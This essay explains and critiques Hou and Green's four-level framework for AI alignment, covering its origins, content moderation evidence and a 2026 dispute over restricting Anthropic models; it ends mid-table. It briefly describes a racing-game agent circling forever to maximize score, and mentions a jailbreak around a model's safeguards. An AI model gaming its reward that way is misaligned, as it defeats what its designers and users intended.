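# Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green's Multi-Level Framework for AI Alignment

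## What is the framework, and where did it come from?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in ways compatible with human values. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green (2023) argue that this is several problems, because people pursue values at four levels at once: individual (which includes families), organizational, national and global. The values at each level affect the values at the others. They think AI will be truly aligned with human values only if the levels are also aligned with each other.

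In their short paper, Hou and Green offer a set of questions for each level, a sketch of how the levels affect one another, and one worked example about moderating social media posts. They report no experiments, use no mathematics and propose no new way to train or test an AI system.

### Alignment and its two parts

The paper starts from a distinction that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, drew in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) between the technical and normative parts of alignment. The technical part is how to build chosen values into an AI system so that it follows them reliably. The normative part is which values, if any, the system should be given. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still introduces alignment in these terms.

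An example from Gabriel shows a purely technical failure. Researchers trained an AI agent to maximize its score in a racing game called CoastRunners. The agent found that it could score highly by going round in circles forever, and never finished the race. Everyone agreed that the agent should race, but the score was a poor measure of that goal. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking.

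The normative part would remain even if engineers never made such a mistake again. Hou and Green give the example of a system that must be both fast and accurate at a morally significant task, such as deciding which posts a platform removes. If making the system faster makes it less accurate, no design can maximize both, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis," that engineers can finish their part first and load in the values afterwards. He concentrates on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories that also maximize something, such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. It suits rights much less well, because they rule out certain acts however much good those acts would do. The choice of method may therefore already narrow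 the choice of values. Having the system infer its values from human behavior does not help either, because someone must still choose whose behavior it learns from, and those people may be wrong about what they ought to do.

Hou and Green take up only the normative part, and they answer a narrower question than its definition suggests. They ask who has to settle on values, and at what scale, and mostly leave it to others to say what the values should be. They write that other recent papers, citing two by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, deal with the content of a solution, while their own concerns the "social context in which those content-focused solutions must exist". Gabriel had also worried about who has the right to decide, given how much people's moral beliefs differ, and he proposed looking for fair processes of choosing. Hou and Green don't propose a process, but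 they usefully sort the parties who would have to take part in one.

### From a student fellowship to a workshop paper

The framework began as an undergraduate project at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California. In September 2021, the university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics named Hou one of eleven Hackworth Fellows in *Introducing the 2021-22 Hackworth Fellows*. Fellows spend an academic year on a project in applied ethics. Under the current terms, according to the Center's *Hackworth Fellowships*, they work four to five hours a week and receive $4,000.

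Green was Hou's mentor. According to the Markkula Center's *Trusting the Process* (2023), the two spent an academic quarter reading papers and discussing topics, then tried out ideas, including content moderation, machine learning and alignment. Hou said that she "went in not sure where it would end up". Content moderation became the paper's example.

Hou presented the work in a talk of about four minutes at the Center's student showcase on 17 May 2022. On 25 July 2022 the Center published Hou and Green's essay *A Multilevel Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. Green then suggested that they submit a paper to the Machine Learning Safety Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Hou hesitated to submit an ethics paper to such a technical venue, but the workshop accepted it. They presented it as a virtual poster on 9 December 2022, and the organizers gave it one of ten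 Best Paper Awards. The paper appeared on arXiv, an open repository of research papers, on 10 January 2023.

Hou and Green kept most of the essay's wording in the arXiv text, including a note that the physicist Max Tegmark had recently described a similar-sounding idea. They cut the essay's opening line from *Terminator 2* and its closing joke about the film. They also removed company names from the critical passages. The essay lists YouTube, Facebook and Google as businesses with an incentive to put profit before social good, and describes how Facebook ranks posts. The arXiv text attributes the same incentive and practice to unnamed "companies", and mentions Google and YouTube only in a statistic about automatic flagging. Hou and Green also credited Gabriel for his two-part division, which they had used in the essay without naming him.

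Hou and Green made two larger additions. They added a sentence to the content moderation section calling international governance of content moderation "simply not feasible in our pluralistic world". They also added an appendix on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. For it, they filled in a questionnaire from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the workshop's organizers had offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained how their work bears on existential risk. That may be why Hou and Green added the appendix, though they don't give a reason.

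The sentence on feasibility is short but important. In the essay, Hou and Green said that national values must support human flourishing worldwide. In the paper, they repeat this but concede that nobody can govern this particular problem at the global level. They also softened the conclusion a little, changing attention to all four levels from a condition of "any progress" on the normative side of alignment to a condition of "good progress".

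Hou is now a doctoral student in computer science at New York University, where she studies the harms of AI systems in real use. Stanford RegLab's page *Betty Hou* lists her as a 2026 summer graduate fellow. Green is director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center and, according to the Center's page *Brian Green*, teaches AI ethics and space ethics in Santa Clara's engineering school.

### The Markkula Center's approach to ethics

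The Center has a method of its own, which it publishes as *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2021) and last revised in November 2021, during Hou's fellowship year. A person who follows it identifies the ethical issue, gathers the facts (including who has a stake in the outcome), evaluates the options, chooses one and tests it, then acts and looks back at how it went. The evaluation runs through six "lenses", each of them a short version of a school of moral thought. They ask in turn:

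- which option best respects people's rights
- which gives people what they are due
- which does the most good and the least harm
- which serves the community as a whole
- which a person of good character would choose
- which takes account of relationships and feelings

The lenses can support different conclusions, and the user then has to weigh them. Kwan, McLean and Raicu (2021) explain in *Introduction to "A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making"* that the method is meant to help people notice issues they would otherwise have missed. They say it does not tell anyone the right thing to do and is not an "ethics algorithm", because no such thing exists.

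The community lens rests on the idea of the common good. In their 1992 essay *The Common Good*, which the Center has since updated, Velasquez, Andre and colleagues define it as the state in which the systems, institutions and environments that everyone depends on work to everyone's benefit. Their examples include peace among nations and affordable health care. The first obstacle they describe is pluralism. People disagree about what a good life is, so they may never agree on which shared systems to support.

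Some of this vocabulary appears in the alignment paper. Hou and Green use "flourishing" at both ends of their scale, for what makes a single life fulfilling and for the test that a nation's values must pass globally. They mention a "common good perspective" once, which they say might favor heavy moderation of online posts to limit social harm, while restricting free expression. The two frameworks are also similar in structure. The Center opens its decision-making framework by saying that ethics concerns "all these levels", meaning individuals, organizations and governments, and society as a whole.

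Hou and Green worked at the Center, and readers there would have found their language familiar. But they cite none of these documents, and the words are much older than the Center. Velasquez and colleagues trace the common good back to Plato, Aristotle and Cicero. The framework may draw directly on the Center's documents, but nothing in the paper establishes that. The resemblance still helps in reading the paper, because the four-level framework, like the Center's method, helps people notice things and leaves the verdict to them.

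### The four levels

Hou and Green label the lowest level "Individual & Familial". Here they ask people which role models and ways of life they want to imitate, how they define success, what sacrifices they are willing to make, and which ethical values they put first. They don't mention AI in any of these questions. They seem to think that people work out what a good life is through everyday choices, and that an AI system can't serve people well if those people have never asked themselves what they want from life.

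The organizational level covers corporations, state and local governments, universities, churches, social movements and other civil society groups. An organization has to ask what values it operates on, which of them it builds into its products and services, and what role it plays in society. It must also ask what counts as success, what metrics it uses to judge that, and how it is involved in wider AI alignment efforts. The question about metrics is probably the sharpest in the paper. A social media company that measures success by engagement will rank posts by the likes, comments, shares or viewing time it expects them to draw, and its AI system will optimize for that measure at great scale.

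Oddly, the framework puts a state legislature that regulates AI companies on the same level as both those companies and a church. Its laws bind people much as national laws do, but the framework treats them as one organization acting on another.

Hou and Green ask few questions at the national level and mostly describe what governments might want. They say every nation has values, stated or unstated, that determine its goals for AI. A country that wants to be a global power may invest in a domestic AI industry and regulate the use of AI to nudge users toward particular views. One that wants to promote freedom may leave development to competing firms. A country may also try to make its own AI morally sound and encourage or require other countries to do the same. Hou and Green do not say how a nation should find out whether its values are good, or whose values count when citizens and leaders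 disagree.

The largest questions arise at the global level, where humankind has to consider what kind of future it wants. Hou and Green consider the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen aims for the world's governments, a good start, but say they cover only the preconditions of survival and flourishing. They also ask about the common goals of civilization, the purpose of human existence and the place of AI in it. They ask whether that purpose is to "survive, raise children, live in society, seek the truth". In November 2023 they proposed five foundational values that closely resemble this list. They also ask what political and economic systems are ultimately for, and what powerful nations and corporations need to give up for the sake of the poor and the earth.

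Hou and Green allow for levels between the four, and give as their example the European Union, which sits between the national and global levels. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has strongly influenced the internet and data, and through them AI. By the same reasoning, Hou and Green could have placed state governments between organizations and nations, which would remove the oddity above.

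The global level differs from the others because nobody is in charge of humanity as managers are of a company or a government is of a country, so there is nobody in that position whose values would have to change. When Hou and Green write about the global level, they sometimes mean international institutions, chiefly the United Nations, and sometimes the welfare of everyone on earth. The United Nations can put pressure on a company itself, whereas the welfare of everyone on earth is a standard that somebody would have to use to press the company to change.

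### How the levels influence one another

Each of the four levels can influence the other three, so there are twelve influences. Hou and Green never list all twelve together. They discuss most of them in a few paragraphs and the rest in the content moderation example. The table collects what they say. An influence counts as thin if they mention it without describing a case or explaining how it works.

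| From | To | Example in the paper | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Organizational | People choose whether to buy a technology; users give feedback to platforms | Clear |
| Individual | National | Elections | Thin; they call the influence itself "quite underdeveloped" |
| Individual | Global | Organizations such as the United Nations | Thin; same remark |
| Organizational | Individual | Platforms rank posts by engagement and so shape what users see | Clear |
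| Organizational | National | A powerful organization helps to sway national interests | Thin |
| Organizational | Global | Engagement ranking affects global discourse | Thin |
| National | Individual | Laws and other expectations about behavior | Clear |
| National | Organizational | Laws and regulations on technology companies | Clear |
| National | Global | War; energy policies that drive or limit climate change | Clear |
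| Global | Individual | International treaties | Thin |
| Global | Organizational | UN pressure, for example through the Sustainable Development Goals | Thin |
| Global | National | The UN and other international expectations | Thin |

The least detailed entries mostly involve the global level. Six of the twelve influences run to or from it, and only the influence of nations on the global level gets a real example. Some of the others may not be direct influences. Governments hold the seats at the United Nations, so individuals mostly have to go through a government to affect its decisions. Treaties bind the states that join them and reach most people through national law. If this is right, individuals and the global level are connected largely through nations, and there are fewer than twelve separate links. Hou and Green describe something similar in their discussion of content moderation,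 where they trace chains of influence, such as one from nations through organizations to individuals.

Hou and Green's brief treatment of companies' influence on governments is more surprising. They start by observing that AI usually comes from organizations, often for-profit ones, yet they give the political power of those organizations half a sentence and do not mention lobbying. The framework also does not include influences within a level. Rival companies push each other to release products sooner, and rival states watch each other's weapons programs. Neither pressure crosses between levels, so a reader who follows only the links in the table would miss both.

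### Three goals for companies that build AI

Hou and Green draw one piece of direct advice from this picture. A company that looks only at itself will often find a single motive for building AI, which is to make money. Once it considers the other levels, they write, three further goals "should become visible": its AI development should align with the needs of individuals and families, align with national interests, and contribute to human survival and flourishing globally. The method is to start with the decision-maker and ask what it owes to each of the other levels. This is the easiest part of the paper to apply, since a company could go through the three goals before it releases a product.

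It would run into difficulty because needs, interests and flourishing are different kinds of thing. A person may want the posts a platform shows them but need something else. A national interest can be whatever the current government declares it to be. In one of Hou and Green's own examples, a country regulates AI to nudge its people toward approved views. A company that builds its systems to comply has aligned them with the country's interests as its government sees them, and has quite possibly failed the individuals who live there. Hou and Green do not rank the three goals or say how to trade one against another. They come closest when discussing content moderation, where they say that agreement between a company and its nation is not enough, because the nation's values must themselves support human flourishing worldwide. That would rank the global goal above the national one, but it does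 not settle what happens when the global goal conflicts with the needs of particular individuals.

Hou and Green partly explain why a profit-seeking company would adopt these goals by describing the outside pressures on it. Customers can refuse to buy, legislatures can pass laws, and international bodies can apply pressure. Customers and legislatures can cost a company money. International pressure is weaker, at least as Hou and Green describe it, so a company has the least commercial reason to pursue the goal that concerns humanity as a whole.

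## Does the framework explain its own example, content moderation?

Hou and Green apply their framework to one case, the moderation of social media posts, and trace three chains of influence. In one, companies pursue profit at the expense of their users. In another, national laws shape what companies remove and therefore what users see. The last runs upward, from users through companies and governments to the world. The chains help sort out who can do what about a harmful platform, but they explain the harm less well. Experiments on real platforms give little support to the claim that engagement ranking polarizes users, and the argument against US law needs premises that Hou and Green don't supply.

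### What the YouTube figure measures

Hou and Green open the example with a statistic from Google. Between April and June 2022, automatic flagging led to the review of over 90% of the videos that YouTube later removed. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022* gives the share as 93% of more than 4.4 million videos.

The share has risen since. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, automated systems were the first to flag 96.5% of the videos removed in the last three months of 2024. The dates come from BOOM's *YouTube Removes 9.5 Million Videos, India Leads in Takedown*. For July to September 2025, the share was 98% (11.89 million of 12.14 million), calculated from the numbers in The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*.

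Hou and Green use the figure to show the speed and scale of automated moderation, which it does, but it doesn't measure accuracy. It counts only videos that YouTube removed, so it leaves out harmful videos that nobody caught, and every harmless video that the system gets removed by mistake increases it. Appeals give some idea of the mistakes. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Google's *Appeals*, creators appealed against 482,453 removals and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, about 15% of the number of appeals. Most creators didn't appeal, so nobody can calculate an overall error rate from these numbers.

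Some more direct figures come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, which requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared what eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. For content from its users, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% (the share of items the system catches that break the rules) and a recall of 0.15% (the share of rule-breaking items that it catches).

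If Google calculated all three figures from the same set of items, only about 1.1% of those items broke the rules. A system that caught nothing would then have scored 98.9% for accuracy too. The recall figure is so low that Google probably defined recall in an unusual way. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous six months, contains the opposite claim, that automated systems detect the "overwhelming majority" of violating content.

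In the same report, Google gives a more useful measure, the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. Google estimates this share by having people judge the videos in a sample of views. Between April and June 2025, it was 0.14–0.15% worldwide, excluding spam. This measure is closer to what a user would care about, but it still relies on Google's own rules, and Hou and Green want people to ask whether a company has chosen the right rules.

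### Removing posts and ranking posts

Companies want to maximize shareholder value, so they rank posts by engagement and use each person's past behavior to choose what to show next. Users stay longer and see more advertising. Hou and Green write that users end up in echo chambers and become polarized because they no longer meet opinions that differ from their own, and that this in turn affects whole nations and "global discourse".

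All of this is about ranking, though Hou and Green present it as an example of content moderation. A moderation system checks posts against rules and decides which to remove or limit, and a ranking system orders the rest. For YouTube, Google lists removing content that breaks the rules separately from raising "authoritative voices". Moderation and ranking overlap when a platform leaves a borderline post up but recommends it less, which YouTube also does.

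A company could moderate perfectly and still do everything in Hou and Green's chain. It could remove every threat and every piece of child abuse material within seconds, then fill its users' feeds with lawful posts that make them hate each other. The remedies also differ. Hou and Green's warning that heavy moderation restricts freedom of expression is about removing posts. A platform that changes its ranking doesn't take down any posts, although it changes whose posts get noticed.

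The commercial part of the chain is sound. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and those users spent substantially less time on the platforms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found that people engaged more with X when they switched to its algorithmic feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

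### Does engagement ranking polarize users?

Most of the experiments measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other political side. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The 2020 experiments are evidence against Hou and Green's account. Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting users, more than 20,000 on each platform, to keep their normal feed or see the newest posts first for three months. Users who saw the newest posts first saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their polarization did not change detectably. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, covers two companion experiments with the same outcome. Researchers reduced reshared posts in one and posts from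 sources that shared the user's politics in the other. The second comes closest to testing Hou and Green's echo chamber explanation.

Switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects, however. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. The 2020 users had also lived with an algorithm before their experiment began, so the null result does not rule out that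 it had already affected them.

This helps Hou and Green less than it might seem to. Even the people who switched X's algorithm on showed no measurable increase in affective polarization (hostility to the other party), though their opinions changed.

The best evidence for Hou and Green comes from experiments that changed the content of feeds directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, a browser extension moved such posts down some users' feeds and added them to others'. Among the 1,256 users, those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.11 degrees, and those who saw more cooled by 2.48, each compared with a control group. The estimates are rough, with a 95%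 confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. They compared normal ranking with five alternatives, such as moving up posts that show compassion and curiosity, or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, enough to reverse about two and a half years of its average growth in the US. Only two of the five alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing a whole platform might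 have a larger effect.

A feed's content can therefore make people slightly more or less hostile. Whether engagement ranking puts the hostile posts there is a separate question. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so engagement ranking probably promotes political posts in general. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a more direct test, a controlled experiment in which ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more extreme content. This supports Hou and Green's mechanism, though a controlled experiment is very different from a live feed.

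Hou and Green state as fact that engagement ranking "leads to echo chambers and polarization", which is too strong a claim on current evidence. In experiments on live platforms, changing the posts in a feed can shift hostility by a degree or two, but none of these experiments isolates engagement as the cause.

Stray and colleagues' results also complicate the conflict between profit and users that begins the chain. The alternative rankings cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but raised it on X by 0.32, so X might have made money by depolarizing its users. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences of social media, so some of X's users might have complained about the change.

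### What happened in Myanmar

Hou and Green's gravest example is Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hou and Green blame misalignment between organizations and individuals. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, but it also said that an independent and thorough examination was still needed to establish how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

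Much of the hate came from the army. In their 2022 essay, Hou and Green cite an investigation by Paul Mozur of *The New York Times*, who described military personnel running fake accounts and pages that posed as fan pages for pop stars and national heroes. The army, a part of the state, was using a company's product against people in its own country. The framework can describe that as a conflict between the national and individual levels, but the company's profit motive doesn't explain why the army did it.

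Facebook was also badly prepared to moderate what the army and its supporters posted. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 the company had only two people who could review problem posts in Burmese. Profit may well have been behind the shortage, since reviewers cost money. But ranking didn't cause it, because Facebook would have needed Burmese-speaking reviewers just as badly if its feed had shown the newest posts first.

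Algorithmic promotion fits Hou and Green's account best but is the hardest part to measure. Amnesty International argued in 2022, partly from leaked company documents, that Facebook's algorithms had actively spread anti-Rohingya content. That may be right, but nobody can test how many people would have been spared in 2017 if Facebook's feed had been different.

In their appendix, Hou and Green write that if businesses aligned their systems with individual, national and global needs, this could "remove the possibility" of anyone exploiting AI as people did in Myanmar. Better moderation and different ranking would surely have helped there, but a company that had aligned itself with the national interest as Myanmar's army defined it would have made things worse.

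### How much does national law explain?

National law shapes moderation, as Hou and Green claim. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company restricted over 27 million items on its platforms Facebook and Instagram under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half. Meta attributes the fall to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia.

Companies' own rules seem to matter more than national law. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions in the EU on its own initiative under its terms of service, compared with about 419,000 after notices of illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues found that such numbers are unreliable. YouTube entered only about 170,000 of the 30 million in the EU's public database, where all of them should appear. Still, anyone who wants to know why a post disappeared will usually learn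 more from the platform's rules than from national law.

Hou and Green are most critical of the US. They argue that it values individual freedom and therefore regulates moderation very little. They conclude that the law is not aligned with society's needs, because society has suffered harm even though companies may be complying with every relevant rule. But the harm alone doesn't show that the law is misaligned, just as deaths on roads where everyone obeys the speed limit don't alone prove that the limit is wrong. Hou and Green would have to show that platforms caused the harm, that a better law would have prevented it, and that preventing it would have justified the loss of freedom. If Americans really do put freedom first, as Hou and Green suppose, their law may express the nation's values accurately and still allow a good deal of harm.

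Hou and Green would also have to show that the US could pass such a law. The First Amendment protects most hateful and false speech from government punishment, so Congress could not simply order platforms to remove it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms exercise their own freedom of speech when they choose and arrange posts according to their standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Ranking posts by engagement is close to this, so Congress may have more room to regulate ranking than removal.

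Hou and Green also don't mention Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Mentioning it would help their case, because Congress passed the law and could repeal it, which would give companies more to fear from harmful posts. But repeal would do little about lawful posts, since the victims would still have no grounds to sue.

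Hou and Green's account of US law is also now out of date. They list copyright infringement and criminal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, as the only things companies have to moderate. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act adds one kind of content to the list but doesn't regulate how platforms rank content.

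The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, is closer to what Hou and Green seem to want. The largest platforms must assess the risks that their systems, including ranking, pose to public debate and fundamental rights, and must act to reduce them. They must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has used this power cautiously. Its first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Fixing these problems would not change how X ranks posts.

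### From users upward, and from Europe outward

In Hou and Green's upward chain, companies respond to feedback from users, companies sway national interests, and nations change the international order. Hou and Green think the EU did the last of these with its privacy law, the GDPR. They don't give an example of the whole chain, and the GDPR illustrates only the last step because EU institutions wrote it.

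The link from users to companies is weak if feedback means complaints. Users were the first to flag fewer than 3% of the videos YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2024. Under the DSA, EU users can take disputes over a platform's decisions to an independent body, but the body needs the platform's cooperation. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube sent it no content.

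Users have far more influence through what they watch and like, which is also feedback and which ranking systems respond to constantly. So Hou and Green describe much the same process twice, once as a company failing its users and once as users influencing a company. They could reconcile the two by distinguishing what people click on from what they would want on reflection. Their questions about what makes a life fulfilling would be a good place to start, but they don't apply them to the example.

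As for the last link, the GDPR did have effects abroad, partly because other countries, such as Brazil, passed similar laws. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Platform moderation under the DSA shows less sign of it. Google typically blocks illegal content only in the country where it is illegal, but may enforce its own policies worldwide. An EU rule on content will therefore change what YouTube shows in Kenya or Brazil mainly if Google adds it to those policies. Meta moved the other way in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech with the DSA in full force. It wrote in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had since cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%.

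The DSA's reporting rules are also limited by language. The largest platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language, but not for other languages such as Burmese. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages in the second half of 2025, and X for seven.

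## Must all the levels agree, and on which values?

Hou and Green demand that all four levels be aligned with each other. Their writings mostly support a modest version of this demand, in which values at different levels must be compatible but need not be the same. That version is plausible, but it leaves open who should give way when levels conflict. The five values Hou and Green proposed for all levels in November 2023 don't resolve this either.

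### The water balloon

Hou and Green state the consistency claim in the body of the paper but argue for it only in the appendix on existential risk. If engineers aligned AI at the level of governments, nations would still be in conflict because their governments want different things, and Hou and Green point to the divide between democracies and autocracies. If AI instead helped each nation align its population with its government, oppressive autocracies would become stronger, and the world as a whole would be worse aligned than before. Hou and Green say that the same is true of the other levels, and that alignment must run from top to bottom, or the problem "squeezes out into the other levels, like a water balloon about to burst."

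Hou and Green give no reason to think that there is a fixed amount of misalignment, as there is of water in a balloon. Some improvements at one level make nothing worse at the others. For example, more Burmese-speaking moderators at Facebook would have helped in Myanmar without causing problems elsewhere.

The point about autocracies is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion. Using AI to bring people into line with their rulers is wrong because the rulers should change instead. Requiring the levels to agree doesn't rule this out. If one regime governed the whole world and used AI to win everyone over, the values at all four levels would agree. Hou and Green would surely reject such a world, because they want AI to serve human moral values, and a regime can get people to believe almost anything. So agreement between the levels isn't enough to make an outcome good, and somebody has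 to say which values the levels should agree on.

### The same values, or compatible ones?

The consistency claim could mean that values must be the same at every level or, more weakly, that they may differ as long as people at one level can pursue theirs without defeating those of another.

The best evidence for the strong reading is a passage in the appendix about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Hou and Green write that an AGI could bring much greater social benefit if a country's organizations followed "one definition of success" and countries were "united on a definition of global flourishing". But they don't say that this much agreement is necessary for AGI to do good.

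Most of what Hou and Green write elsewhere fits the weak reading better. In the framework paper, they ask for solutions that are "integrated and coherent" across the levels. They are more explicit in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023), where they expect societies to interpret values differently and require only that these values be "consistent enough at the global level to permit sustainable human existence."

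The weak reading also fits better with Hou and Green's concession that nobody can govern content moderation globally. If alignment required the same values everywhere, that concession would come close to an admission that alignment is impossible.

How much agreement is "enough" depends on how widely an AI system is used. Two countries with opposite speech laws can coexist while each uses its own platforms, but they come into conflict when one company serves both. Hou and Green seem to recognize this, since they say that an AGI built on one country's values might have to be restricted to that country.

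### What if nobody can steer the system?

Hou and Green argue in an appendix that any proposed solution to existential risk that doesn't consider how the four levels fit together will be "flawed, and therefore not real". This doesn't follow, because a flawed solution can still solve part of a problem. Slightly later, they say only that such solutions are likely to be less effective and less comprehensive. By November 2023 they were saying that solutions that leave out a level "cannot be complete", which is much easier to defend.

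The obvious objection to the severe version is that a powerful system nobody can steer is dangerous whatever values societies share. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the US think tank the Center for American Progress, quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of the most capable AI into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as mass job losses. Agreement between levels would probably reduce misuse, since fewer people would have a reason to turn AI against others, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. The boat-racing agent went round in circles even though everyone agreed that it should race. If an engineer found a way to make powerful systems stop reliably when told to, that would solve part of the problem, even if the engineer had never considered the global level.

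Hou and Green could answer that a reliable way to steer AI gives more power to whoever steers it, including an autocrat, and that companies under commercial pressure may not bother to use it. That is a good reason to call the engineer's solution incomplete, but people who agreed on every value would still need that solution.

Hou and Green may have missed this because of their example. They say the alignment problem runs on a "continuous spectrum" from content moderation to AGI and existential risk. But in content moderation, companies could change their ranking systems whenever they wanted to, and the question was whether they had reason to, so the example can't show what happens once nobody has that choice.

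### Who should have prevailed in June 2026?

A recent dispute that Hou and Green have not discussed involved all four of their levels. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Rozenshtein writes that the company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, and that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government did not publish its legal basis, and it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

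The government feared that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that would help people carry out cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new frontier models.

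The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

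The framework helps show who had no say in this settlement. Hou and Green set three goals for companies, and alignment with national interests is only one of them. Anthropic and the government agreed on terms without the users who had lost access or the countries many of them lived in. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI. The water balloon comparison fits here, because an agreement between two levels left a problem at another. There may also be a domestic problem. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's approach, warns that a government that secretly decides who gets new models early could favor one political party before an election.

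But Hou and Green give no way to decide who should have prevailed. Users' needs favored keeping the models available, while the government thought the national interest favored withdrawing them. Hou and Green would then ask whether the nation's values support human flourishing worldwide, and both sides could have said yes. Keeping a cyberweapon from hostile states protects people everywhere, and so does giving defenders a tool that finds flaws in their software. Which mattered more depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and agreeing on values would not settle that.

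The two sides disagreed largely about the evidence and who had the right to judge it, and not very much about values. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a process with meaningful standards, and the Center for American Progress would add court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override the president. These proposals cover who decides and how the losing side can appeal, which Hou and Green leave out. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models.

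### Five values for every level

Hou and Green address which values to agree on in *Foundational Moral Values*, a paper they presented at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on AI and moral philosophy. They call the four levels the "form" of a solution to alignment and say that a solution also needs content. For that content, they propose five values that they think any human group needs to last. They also sort the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals under the five values to show that the world already accepts them.

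| Foundational value | Why humans need it | UN goals sorted under it |
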